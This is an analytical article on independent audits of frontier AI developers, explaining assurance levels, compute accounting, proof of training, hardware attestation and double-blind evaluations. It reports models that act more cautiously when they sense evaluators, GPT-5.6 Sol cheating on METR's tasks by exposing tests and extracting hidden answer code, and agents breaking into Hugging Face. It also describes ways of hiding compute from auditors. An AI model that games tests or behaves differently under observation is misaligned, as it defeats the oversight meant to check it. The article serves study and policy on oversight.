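The paper's sample AAL-2 conclusion is more definite than the one for AAL-1 because it states what the auditors established, not only what they failed to find. The auditors say they "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations" and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure for this deployment. However, the wording overstates their work if they reran only the sample of evaluations that the AAL-2 method requires. The conclusion also doesn't address whether the procedure was adequate.

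#### Who can do this work

AAL-2 calls for one or more accredited evaluation organisations. Few organisations know enough about AI, biology, information security and corporate governance to do everything themselves, so a lead auditor may hire subcontractors but takes responsibility for the result. Brundage told Fortune that startups or existing accounting, assurance and testing firms could take on the work.

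Auditors must disclose the terms of the engagement and avoid depending too heavily on one client. People who recently left the developer should observe a cooling-off period before auditing it. Experts are scarce, so a long wait could exclude many of the people who understand the systems best. The paper suggests that former employees could instead do a narrow technical job as subcontractors. This creates a risk that the subcontractor does all the real work and the lead auditor leads in name only. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing and may help here.

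Frontier AI auditors can be "accredited" only if somebody accredits them, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a new programme for this, with a basic qualification and extra endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. California has started to build something related. Its governor signed a law in September that sets standards for independent verification organisations, and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A group of experts will advise in November on whether the state should also define an adequate AI audit. Without a definition, a registered evaluator could meet the rules for evaluators and still carry out a weak audit.

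### One claim at both levels

Suppose a company publicly claims that its model "cannot reliably help with novel cyberattacks" and hires an auditor to check the claim at AAL-1. The auditor tests the model on a private set of hacking tasks, with and without its filters, and the model fails nearly all of them. The head of safety explains the release process in an interview, and the auditor receives a signed statement that the tested version is the one customers will use. After three weeks, the auditor reports finding no evidence against the claim.

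The company later pays for an AAL-2 audit. Over six months, the new auditor reruns some of the company's hacking tests and notices that staff gave the model only one attempt at each task. With ten attempts and better tools, the model completes more of them. The company changes its claim to state how many attempts and which tools it covers. The auditor also finds that the release committee read the test results before approving the launch, and that the public model matches the audited one.

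| Doubt about the claim | After AAL-1 | After AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Could a better tester get attacks out of the model? | Largely open | Smaller, though new methods may appear |
| Do customers use the version that the auditor tested? | The company says so | The model matches, but some settings may differ |
| Did the company leave out bad results? | Open | Less likely, at least in the sampled tests |
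| Did staff follow the release policy? | The documents and the head of safety say so | Records and interviews support it for this release |
| Does the company have a more dangerous model elsewhere? | Open | Open for models outside the sample |

The chance of catching a misreported test depends heavily on the sample. Suppose the company ran 40 tests and misreported two. An auditor who picks ten at random and reruns them correctly has about a 44% chance of catching at least one of the two. Rerunning 20 raises the chance to about 76%, for roughly twice the work. These figures assume that the auditor has a full list of the tests. If the company left the two worst tests off the list, no sample from it would include them.

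An auditor would do better to choose some tests by risk, because a misreported result on bioweapons matters more than one on spelling. But choosing by risk requires judgment, and a company that can predict the auditor's choices will know which results to take the most care over. Adding some randomly chosen tests would make the selection harder to predict.

The AAL-2 audit has improved both the claim and the evidence for it. The public now knows what "reliably" means, which is probably more useful to a buyer than an auditor's approval of the original wording. Neither audit can determine whether the company should accept the remaining risk.

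### What the levels cost and who should reach them

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 or AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. Prices may fall as auditors automate more of the work and reuse tools they have already built. But if AI becomes more dangerous, auditors may need to spend more on computing power, which could cancel the savings.

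A developer that releases often may save little by choosing AAL-1 over AAL-2. Gomez and colleagues estimate a pace of a little over three major releases a year. At that pace, a separate AAL-1 audit for each release would cost roughly $1 million to $2 million a year, about as much as the starting price of an AAL-2 audit. The company might then learn more from one longer audit that included its release process, with short checks when each new model came out.

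The paper sets AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for only the most advanced. As an illustration, it suggests defining the most advanced as companies that in the past year have produced a system within three months of the state of the art at the time. A regulator would need a more precise definition.

Brundage and colleagues say the right assurance level depends on how much harm a mistaken audit could cause, how strong a company's incentives are to cut corners, and what the extra confidence would cost. It also depends on who will use the audit. An investor comparing two companies may be satisfied with moderate confidence, while rival governments checking each other's promises will want much more. A single standard would be too weak for the governments or needlessly expensive for the investor.

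There are practical reasons too. The paper describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible, and it calls for evidence from pilots before further thresholds are set. It also warns that demanding more audits than qualified auditors can carry out would encourage them to cut corners.

The authors recommend less for now than they think is needed. They say that higher levels may suit companies with strong incentives to cut corners, and elsewhere in the paper they argue that frontier developers have such incentives. By that reasoning, the leading companies may already need an audit that can detect deliberate deception. The authors think AAL-2 is the most that auditors can offer these companies soon, so meeting that goal would not show that AAL-2 is enough.

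A company can also choose different levels for different risks. It could commission an AAL-2 audit of its cyber risks and an AAL-1 audit of how its chatbot affects vulnerable users. An AAL-2 rating means little to a hospital if the audit covered only cyberattacks. The paper says that each report should state its scope, any exclusions and the reasons for them, including a refusal of access.

### Why conclusions expire

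The imaginary company's AAL-1 report might be accurate on the day it comes out. A month later, engineers connect the model to a tool that can run code, which makes it better at helping with cyberattacks, and the report no longer describes the product. Brundage and colleagues say AAL-1 conclusions have a short half-life because of changes like this.

They suggest checking different things on different schedules. Governance and safety culture usually change slowly, so auditors could examine them in depth once or twice a year. A release, a major training run or a serious incident would trigger its own review. The behaviour of a public service can change at any time, and only automated monitoring can keep up with it.

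An audit report can carry a validity period, after which readers should stop relying on it. This is simple to administer and works even at AAL-1, where the auditor leaves after a few weeks. But the expiry date stays the same whatever the company does in the meantime. If the company weakens a filter on the second day, a conclusion marked valid for 90 days will be out of date for almost all of that period.

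The alternative is live certification, which lasts only as long as its conditions hold. A certificate for the cyberattack claim might list the model version, the filter settings and the tools the model can use. The company would tell the auditor before changing any of these. If the auditor judged the change material, meaning important enough to affect the conclusion, they would flag or downgrade the certificate until they had reviewed the change. Information security certification already works similarly, since companies must keep their controls in place and fix weaknesses as conditions change.

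There is not yet an agreed definition of a material change to an AI system. Reviewing every new system prompt would overwhelm auditors and might lead companies to delay useful fixes, but reviewing only new models could let many small changes add up to a very different product without a review. Live certification also depends on someone noticing the changes, which an AAL-2 auditor has only a limited ability to do. Automatic downgrading of certificates first appears among the methods for AAL-3.

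GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators work inside developers continuously and publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. At the release pace Gomez and colleagues describe, reports would appear slightly more often than major models. Embedded evaluators could learn about a change before it reached the public, but readers outside the company might wait up to three months to hear about it unless the evaluators could issue warnings between reports.

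## What the two highest levels would require

The two highest levels are meant to withstand deliberate deception, AAL-3 in most cases and AAL-4 even when the company has planned it carefully.

### AAL-3: everything is in scope

Before an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit, the auditor and the company agree on which systems it will cover. An AAL-3 audit lasts several years and covers every activity from the start. The auditor gets white-box access to all models, including unreleased ones, along with the training data and the full details behind each safety case. The auditor can also interview anyone relevant and continuously read internal messages about safety and security.

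An AAL-2 auditor reads the record of a release decision afterwards, whereas an AAL-3 auditor reviews major decisions as managers make them, such as whether to begin a training run, launch a product or grant an exception to a safety rule. Automated monitors also look for changes in the models' behaviour, deployments and use of computing power.

Brundage and colleagues expect this to expose most concealment and corner-cutting, including significant false statements and large training runs the company did not disclose. Auditors could still miss a company's tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion among several parties, or chips altered before delivery. They could also miss weaknesses that nobody in the industry knows about, such as a bug in open-source code.

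At this level, several auditors would give unredacted reports to an oversight body, which could also inspect the audit. The result would still depend on working monitors and at least one honest, competent auditor, so a reader who believed the company would exploit any weakness in the audit would not rely on it when the stakes were very high.

### AAL-4: assuming the company will cheat

At AAL-4, auditors should notice a breach of any assumption that an important safety claim depends on before the breach causes serious harm. They should be able to find fairly small hidden training runs, copies of a system running without its safeguards, and selective disclosure, even if the company has plenty of money and strong reasons to hide them.

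The paper's sample conclusions show how much harder AAL-4 is to achieve than AAL-3. In the AAL-3 example, the auditors report that there were "no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold." In the AAL-4 example, they confirm that the company kept to limits on fine-tuning for dangerous abilities, "even accounting for potential evasion attempts." Fine-tuning can take a tiny fraction of the computing power of a large training run, so it is much easier to hide.

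Accredited auditors would lead the work, but governments would probably have to take part to give the result legitimacy, enforce it and provide national security information. Some auditors might need security clearances, and a result that several countries rely on might need auditors from each of them. Such an audit is supposed to catch everything except new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in cryptography. That would require all the techniques below to work as intended, and several do not yet exist at the necessary scale.

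### The completeness problem

Both levels require the auditor to know that the company left out nothing important. That is hard partly because a change as small as switching off a safety feature can have serious consequences.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into several checks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, and that the declared test results are correct. They must also account for everything that known data centres did, and make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips. Without this last check, an auditor could confirm every declared training run and still miss a data centre that the company never disclosed.

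Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. Financial auditing standards already allow this, but it only helps when the auditor knows what to ask for.

### Counting chip-hours

Compute accounting means tracking how a company used its computing power, in order to detect undisclosed training or use of models. It works because a chip can do only so much work in a month. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains how a developer could use it to prove that it has not done something, such as train a model above a certain size. The developer would account for every job in its data centres, show that none contributed to training such a model, and show that the jobs add up to the data centres' total capacity.

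Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, which could work for 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. It declares 6 million: 4 million for training a new model, 1.5 million for serving customers and 500,000 for research. The chips' logs record 6.5 million hours of work and 700,000 idle hours, so the company's declaration leaves 500,000 hours of work unexplained.

The amount of computation the gap could hide depends on how fast the chips are. The table is based on the assumptions that each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, or about 1.4 × 10^18 an hour, and that the auditors are looking for undisclosed training runs of 10^25 operations or more.

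| Hidden activity | Chip-hours needed | Could the gap hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| A training run of 10^25 operations | 6.9 million | No, but gaps of this size would add up to one in about 14 months |
| A training run of 10^24 operations | 690,000 | Not in one month, but it could in two |
| Further training of an existing model, with 10^22 operations | 6,900 | Yes, about 70 times over |
| 80 copies of an undeclared model, each using eight chips all month | 461,000 | Yes |
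| Copying a model's weights | Almost none | Yes, and so could a month with no gap at all |

For this month, the auditors could support the AAL-3 conclusion about large runs but not the AAL-4 conclusion about fine-tuning. They would also have to keep a running total, because a company could spread a large run over many months.

The gap may have an innocent explanation, because chips often repeat operations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10^25. If the imaginary company calculated its 4 million training hours from the number of operations that training needs in theory, 12.5% extra work would explain the whole gap.

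A dishonest company could exploit this by declaring 4 million hours for a run that took 3.5 million, blaming repeated operations for the difference, and using the spare 500,000 hours for something else. The accounts would then show no gap for those hours. To catch this, the auditors would have to rerun part of the declared job and time it.

The result also depends on the count of 10,000 chips being complete. If the company has another 2,000 elsewhere, the accounts for the first site can still balance. Power meters can give an independent estimate of how much work a known site did, but Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to learn how to predict the power use and efficiency of a given AI job.

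### Proving that a training run happened as described

Compute accounting shows how much computation the chips did, but auditors also need to know what the chips computed. Proof of training lets them check whether a finished model came from the data and procedure that the developer says produced it.

An auditor can check training by repeating short stretches of it, which are much easier to reproduce than the whole run. According to *SciCheck* (2026), repeating the whole run and comparing the two models doesn't work, because two honest runs that start from different random values end with different and equally valid weights. To allow the shorter check, the developer saves snapshots during training and commits to them in advance, along with the order of the data. The auditor then picks a few snapshots, repeats the next few steps and checks that the result is nearly the same. It will rarely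 be identical because of small rounding differences.

If a company had faked a tenth of a run, a replay of 20 randomly chosen stretches would include at least one fake stretch about 88% of the time, and replaying more would raise that chance. But a company might design its code or data to pass a partial replay, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such tricks as an open problem.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines occasional replays with quick "fingerprints" of the model's behavior during training. The method also lets a verifier ask whether particular data went into the run. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, while the largest frontier models have more than a trillion.

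Zero-knowledge proofs could go further by letting a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else. In principle, anyone could check the proof, so nobody would have to trust an auditor. *OVIG* (2026) finds that such proofs still require too much computation for routine training of large models, and proposes a less demanding method based on signals from the training process.

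Even a perfect proof of training covers only a single run, and the company could have carried out another elsewhere. Auditors would therefore use the two techniques together, subtracting the compute used in each proven run from the total capacity to see how much remains unexplained.

### Logs and chips that outsiders can trust

All of this depends on records that the company could alter. In a typical tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short mathematical fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later changes an entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match, and an outsider who holds a recent one can detect the change. Such a log can show that nobody rewrote the records, but not that the entries were true when written or that every event was logged.

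Hardware attestation reduces the need to trust whoever writes the log. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprint with the one they expected. If the software's source code is public, they can rebuild the software and should get the same fingerprint. If the code is not public, they know only that the chip is running some fixed software, not what that software does.

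*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also proposes that chips sign a record of how many hours they ran. This would make the logs in the chip-hours example much harder to fake. Distinguishing AI workloads from other workloads, or checking what data went into a model, requires different and more detailed methods.

The outsider still has to trust the manufacturer. The protection fails if the secret numbers leak, or if the manufacturer and the data centre's operator work together to cheat. An investor might accept this risk, but a government may not trust a chipmaker in a rival country. AAL-4 auditors would therefore take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering.

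### Inspections, separate teams and informers

Unannounced inspections test whether the records match what is in the building. Inspectors could compare the number of chips with the declared total and question staff before managers had time to prepare them. Inspectors need to know where to go, though, so inspections alone will not uncover a secret site.

AAL-4 also requires several audit teams with no shared dependencies. If each team independently has a 70% chance of spotting a particular deception, three teams will all miss it 2.7% of the time. But the second and third teams add almost nothing if all three rely on the same monitoring software and the company has corrupted it. Brundage and colleagues also want independent experts to attack the verification tools, for example by forging attestations or trying to build a hidden system.

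A whistleblower bounty would pay people inside the company to report what instruments may have missed, such as theft or computing power missing from the accounts. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but their success depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. A secret training run on thousands of chips may need dozens of people, any of whom could report it, while an employee who steals the weights alone has no accomplice to come forward. Bounties may also become less effective if AI agents do much of the work of running a data centre, because fewer people would have to know about a hidden computing job.

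### What "treaty-grade" means

Brundage and colleagues describe the confidence AAL-4 offers as "treaty-grade". The auditing literature has no clear definition of very high assurance, so they borrowed the idea from arms-control verification. They think AAL-4 may eventually be needed to check whether the United States and China are following shared safety and security standards.

A state is unlikely to accept limits on its AI development unless it can detect cheating, because a rival that secretly continues may put it at a disadvantage. But inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see military or commercial secrets. Arms-control specialists call this the transparency-security trade-off, and an AI company faces a version of it whenever it lets an auditor in.

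A data diode, which lets information travel in only one direction, could send auditors a small, agreed stream of data showing that a data centre was still running an audited model. Nobody could use it to send commands into the data centre. Companies could also split sensitive material between auditors so that no single person could leak all of it.

AAL-4 requires more than the treaty verification that Baker and colleagues describe. They confine their analysis to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, which avoids intruding on smaller projects, while AAL-4 is supposed to catch even relatively small hidden jobs. Going that far also has a political drawback. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) warns that some methods of verifying computing work could enable far-reaching monitoring and control of chips. The paper suggests limiting the regulator's powers, for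 instance by having companies supply data voluntarily instead of monitoring them remotely.

### How close the techniques are

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, in both cases only if significant investment began soon. Since then, researchers have made the most progress on ways for outsiders to test a model without either side revealing its secrets.

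The paper could point to one small test of this kind. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) on a trial using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's operator. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, report that GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's systems and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential tests. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. The computers needed only 71 seconds of that, and people took much longer to approve the code.

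Google DeepMind announced a more realistic trial in August 2026. AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested the proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined describes protecting real secrets on both sides as the central milestone that the 2024 test did not reach (*PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*).

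The protection still depended partly on Google. Trask, Messing and colleagues, who include Google and AVERI staff, acknowledge that they could not inspect all the code because rewriting the model to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew and accepted this. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report. The test ran on a single graphics chip, and the next step is to spread the method across many machines, which larger models would require.

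*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the trial as a way to stop test questions from leaking into a model's training, which is a different problem from completeness. An enclave can show that the evaluators tested a particular model, but not that the company has no other models.

NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. Compute accounting seems to have moved more slowly. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated its feasibility as medium and estimated a timescale of under a year, but as of late 2026 no one has published a trial across all of a frontier developer's data centres.

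AAL-3's organisational requirements may be met sooner than its technical ones. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. Brundage and colleagues had suggested embedding auditors as a low-tech way to provide continuous monitoring, similar to the supervision of large banks and American nuclear plants.

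This audit would need more than access to reach AAL-3. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors make friends with the staff and then find it hard to criticise them (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). He also objected to Anthropic's plan to keep the right to redact sensitive material, although Amodei said the company would not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

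A full AAL-3 audit of a leading developer in early 2027 therefore looks unlikely. A limited version is more plausible, with carefully vetted people on site and close checks on a few data centres. The estimate for AAL-4 looks weaker still, because its techniques would have to withstand a determined opponent and most have not been tested under realistic conditions. Both dates depended on investment, so missing them would not prove the levels are impossible.

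### When the model misleads everyone

A company that deceives its auditor has to hide what some of its people know, but a model could behave differently under test without anyone at the company knowing.

In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that the models tended to answer more cautiously and to reason longer and more critically when the person appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do this, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, so an auditor who reads the reasoning may find nothing unusual.

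If a model behaves more cautiously with the staff who build it than with the public, the company's own tests could make it look safer than it is for the public. Tests by an outside auditor who is easy to identify might have the same problem.

Most of the techniques for catching a dishonest company would not catch a model that was deceiving the auditor without the company's knowledge. The company's chip-hours would be fully accounted for, the attestation would confirm that the auditor had tested the right model, and no employee would know of any deception to report. Double-blind testing prevents the model from seeing the exact questions in advance, but the model may still recognise them as a test. Trask and colleagues suggest that an enclave could shut down if a model tried to change its own weights or test environment. That would stop the model from interfering with the test, but would not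 detect one that behaved well until the test was over.

White-box access is more promising. AAL-3 auditors could study the model's internal workings for signs that it distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and look in the training data for anything that taught it to do so. They could also vary who the user appears to be, as Transluce did, and compare the results with records of real conversations.

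Auditors disagree about how much they can learn from those records. Chiodo thinks auditors must sample the model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that reviewing random interactions does not reveal new problems before they happen. Before a release, the auditor has no public conversations to sample and so has to rely on tests that the model may recognise.

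## Why a limited outside review is ranked above self-assessment

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet achievable, so a developer that hires an outside assessor today will usually get something closer to AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues concede that such engagements are "not enough to qualify as audits according to some standards in other domains," but they make them the lowest level of the scale because they provide "meaningful evidence compared to self-assessment alone."

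A short outside review could add evidence and still not deserve to be called an audit. The reason given for ranking it above self-assessment supports only the claim that it adds evidence.

### The argument in steps

The paper gives its reasons in several places. Put together, they form this argument:

1. An outside reviewer has less to gain than the company from finding the system safe.
2. The reviewer brings tests and expertise that the company's staff may lack.
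3. The reviewer sees some information that the public does not.
4. A clean result is therefore evidence beyond the company's own report, even if the review was narrow.

The conclusion is about the outside review and the company's report together. Someone who reads both knows more than someone who reads only the report. It doesn't follow that three weeks of outside testing alone would find more than months of work by staff with full access.

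The argument also holds when the reviewer is not perfectly independent or expert, because it only requires a clean result to be more likely when the system has no serious flaw than when it has one. This condition is easy to meet, but a review that only just meets it adds very little assurance.

### What a clean result is worth

An invented example shows how much the quality of the review matters. Suppose 1,000 developers each have a 20% chance of a material flaw, meaning one serious enough to change a buyer's or regulator's decision. On average, 200 of them will have such a flaw.

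Each developer then assesses itself. Those with a flaw report "no flaw" 80% of the time, because staff miss the problem or play it down. Those without one report "no flaw" 95% of the time. So 160 developers with a flaw and 760 without one report "no flaw", and the chance that any one of these 920 has a flaw is about 17%. The self-assessment lowers the estimate by less than three percentage points, because developers with a flaw report "no flaw" nearly as often as those without one.

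An outside reviewer now examines all 920. The reviewer catches 40% of the flaws and raises a false alarm at 5% of the sound developers.

| Outside review | Flawed developers with a clean result | Sound developers with a clean result | Chance of a flaw after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 760 | 17% |
| Catches 40% of flaws | 96 | 722 | 12% |
| Catches 80% of flaws | 32 | 722 | 4% |
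| Concealment cuts detection to 5% | 152 | 722 | 17% |

The same calculation can be done with odds. After the company's report, the odds of a flaw are 160 to 760. A clean review multiplies those odds by the chance of a clean result if there is a flaw, divided by the chance of a clean result if there is not. For the weaker review, this multiplier is 0.60 divided by 0.95, or about 0.63. If the company hides its flaws so well that the reviewer is equally likely to raise an alarm at flawed and sound developers, the multiplier is 1 and readers learn nothing from the review.

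An alarm from the weaker review would be much more informative than a clean result. The reviewer would raise 102 alarms, of which 64 would be correct, so the chance of a flaw at a flagged developer would rise from 17% to about 63%. On these numbers, a limited review is better at finding flaws than at confirming their absence, which limits its value to a company that mainly wants reassurance.

The detection rates are guesses. Brundage and colleagues describe in words what each level can detect and don't put percentages on it.

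### When the reviewer repeats the company's mistakes

The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the company's, so the reviewer is as likely to catch a flaw the company failed to report as one it reported. That is optimistic, because some flaws are easier for everyone to find.

Suppose the 40 flaws the companies reported are all among the 80 the reviewer could have caught. The reviewer's overall detection rate is still 40%, but the reviewer could catch only 40 of the 160 unreported flaws, or 25%. The chance of a flaw after a clean result is then 14%, not 12%.

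Relying on written representations has a worse effect. If customers are using a riskier version than the one the company tested, and the reviewer accepts a signed statement that the versions are identical, the reviewer will repeat the company's error. If every unreported flaw were of this kind, a clean result would add no evidence to the company's own report, so the chance of a flaw would stay at 17%.

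A useful AAL-1 report would therefore mark which findings came from the reviewer's own tests, so that readers don't count the company's word twice.

### How much less reason to approve?

Outside reviewers do not usually share in the revenue from a launch, but they may want the company to invite them back. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

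An auditor can face that pressure even without being paid a fee. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it works with non-public models and uses computing power for free. It otherwise takes no payment from those companies or their employees, and says it chooses its own research methods.

Companies can also control what a reviewer publishes. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the public summary because METR had received sensitive information. The summary still reported that METR detected more cheating by this model than by any public model it had tested in the same setup, but readers cannot know whether OpenAI's review changed anything else.

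Other reviewers have ordinary business ties to the companies they review. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside the company with employee-like access. Accenture already works with another part of the company to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not mention this possible conflict of interest.

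Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between assurance and consulting. Their rule against depending too heavily on one client would be harder to apply because there are so few frontier developers. Other fields often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but a specialist AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit for AI may have to be higher, or that auditors could take other kinds of work.

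A biased reviewer may still provide some evidence. Suppose the reviewer in the example withholds half of all alarms in the hope of being asked back. Detection drops from 40% to 20% and false alarms from 5% to 2.5%, so the chance of a problem after a clean result is about 15%. That is still below 17%, but a reader who doesn't know about the bias will think it is 12%.

### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

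Some of the best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from a two-year field experiment on industrial pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat already required certain industrial plants to have an outside firm audit their pollution each year, and each plant chose and paid its auditor.

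The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 plants. They picked 233 at random for a new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. The new arrangement had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and measured the pollution again.
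- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in the smoke). The independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

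Under the old system in Gujarat, the auditors were outsiders with measuring instruments and a legal mandate, yet their reports came close to the bottom row of the table above, where a clean result is uninformative. Being outside the company was not enough to make their reports reliable. AAL-1 lets the developer choose and pay the reviewer, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

The Gujarat experiment has limits as evidence about AI reviews. It changed four things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. AI reviews are also harder to check. A second team can measure a chimney again and compare the numbers, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Finally, AI reviewers are in a weaker position than Gujarat's auditors, because the plants had to hire an auditor, while a developer that volunteers for a review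 can respond to a strict reviewer by ending the reviews.

### Different tests, in a hurry

METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used METR's own set of software tasks, shows what outside tests can contribute. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR published these examples so that anyone can weigh them. But the cheating also kept METR from getting a clear answer on its main measurement, the length of task the model can complete, because the result depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

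Reviewers who work with several developers can also compare them. Brundage and colleagues expect these reviewers to notice patterns that no single company could see and to pass on safeguards that work. A team that has studied the best systems could warn a less advanced developer about dangers its own models will soon pose.

Short deadlines reduce these benefits. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model because it had so little time with it. A hurried team is likely to fall back on standard tests, which the company has probably already run. The reviewer's blind spots then overlap with the company's, and a clean result adds least when they do.

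Expecting a review may also lead developers to invest in stronger safeguards earlier, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. The Gujarat results support this only in part. Plants under both arrangements expected an auditor, but those whose auditors had a reason to be honest polluted less. If developers learn that AAL-1 reviewers miss most problems, expecting a review will give them little reason to strengthen their safeguards.

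### Staff who talk to evaluators

Much of the non-public information at AAL-1 comes from employees, through signed statements and interviews. Its value depends on whether they feel free to answer candidly, which a dispute at OpenAI has put in doubt.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Two of them had worked on the investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was the company's main technical contact for METR, the outside organization that examined the incident.

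Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

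Wang gave a different account. She said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove that access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the three fired researchers described (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). The company did not say publicly what the breach was (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

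The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. It reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had hired to help study the Hugging Face logs. Some of them had used disappearing messages with him on the encrypted messaging app Signal. OpenAI said it had not approved Signal for this, but that the app was not the only reason for the dismissals. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to the press, and all three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside.

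The same article describes an earlier disagreement about METR's access, which ended with METR getting a limited inquiry. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

It is unclear from the published accounts whether any of the three lost their job because of contact with evaluators. A company may have good reason to dismiss an employee who leaks secrets, even one whose work includes talking to auditors. But what the remaining staff believe matters for the next reviewer. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. He is a party to the dispute, and no independent survey of OpenAI staff supports his claim. If he is right, staff will be less candid in future interviews, and reviewers may be unable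 to tell.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules on how employees may deal with auditors. These would protect employees who follow them and give the company stronger grounds to act against those who don't. OpenAI says it remains committed to using outside assessors and that it was finalising contracts with them. In October it also disclosed a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research staff assessed its safety systems from inside, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

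### Can a review leave people worse off?

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks a market in AI audits will produce misplaced confidence. He wrote *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* in reply to Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom. Freedman wants governments to license independent verification organisations that would check developers against official safety standards. Developers who opted in would get some protection from liability.

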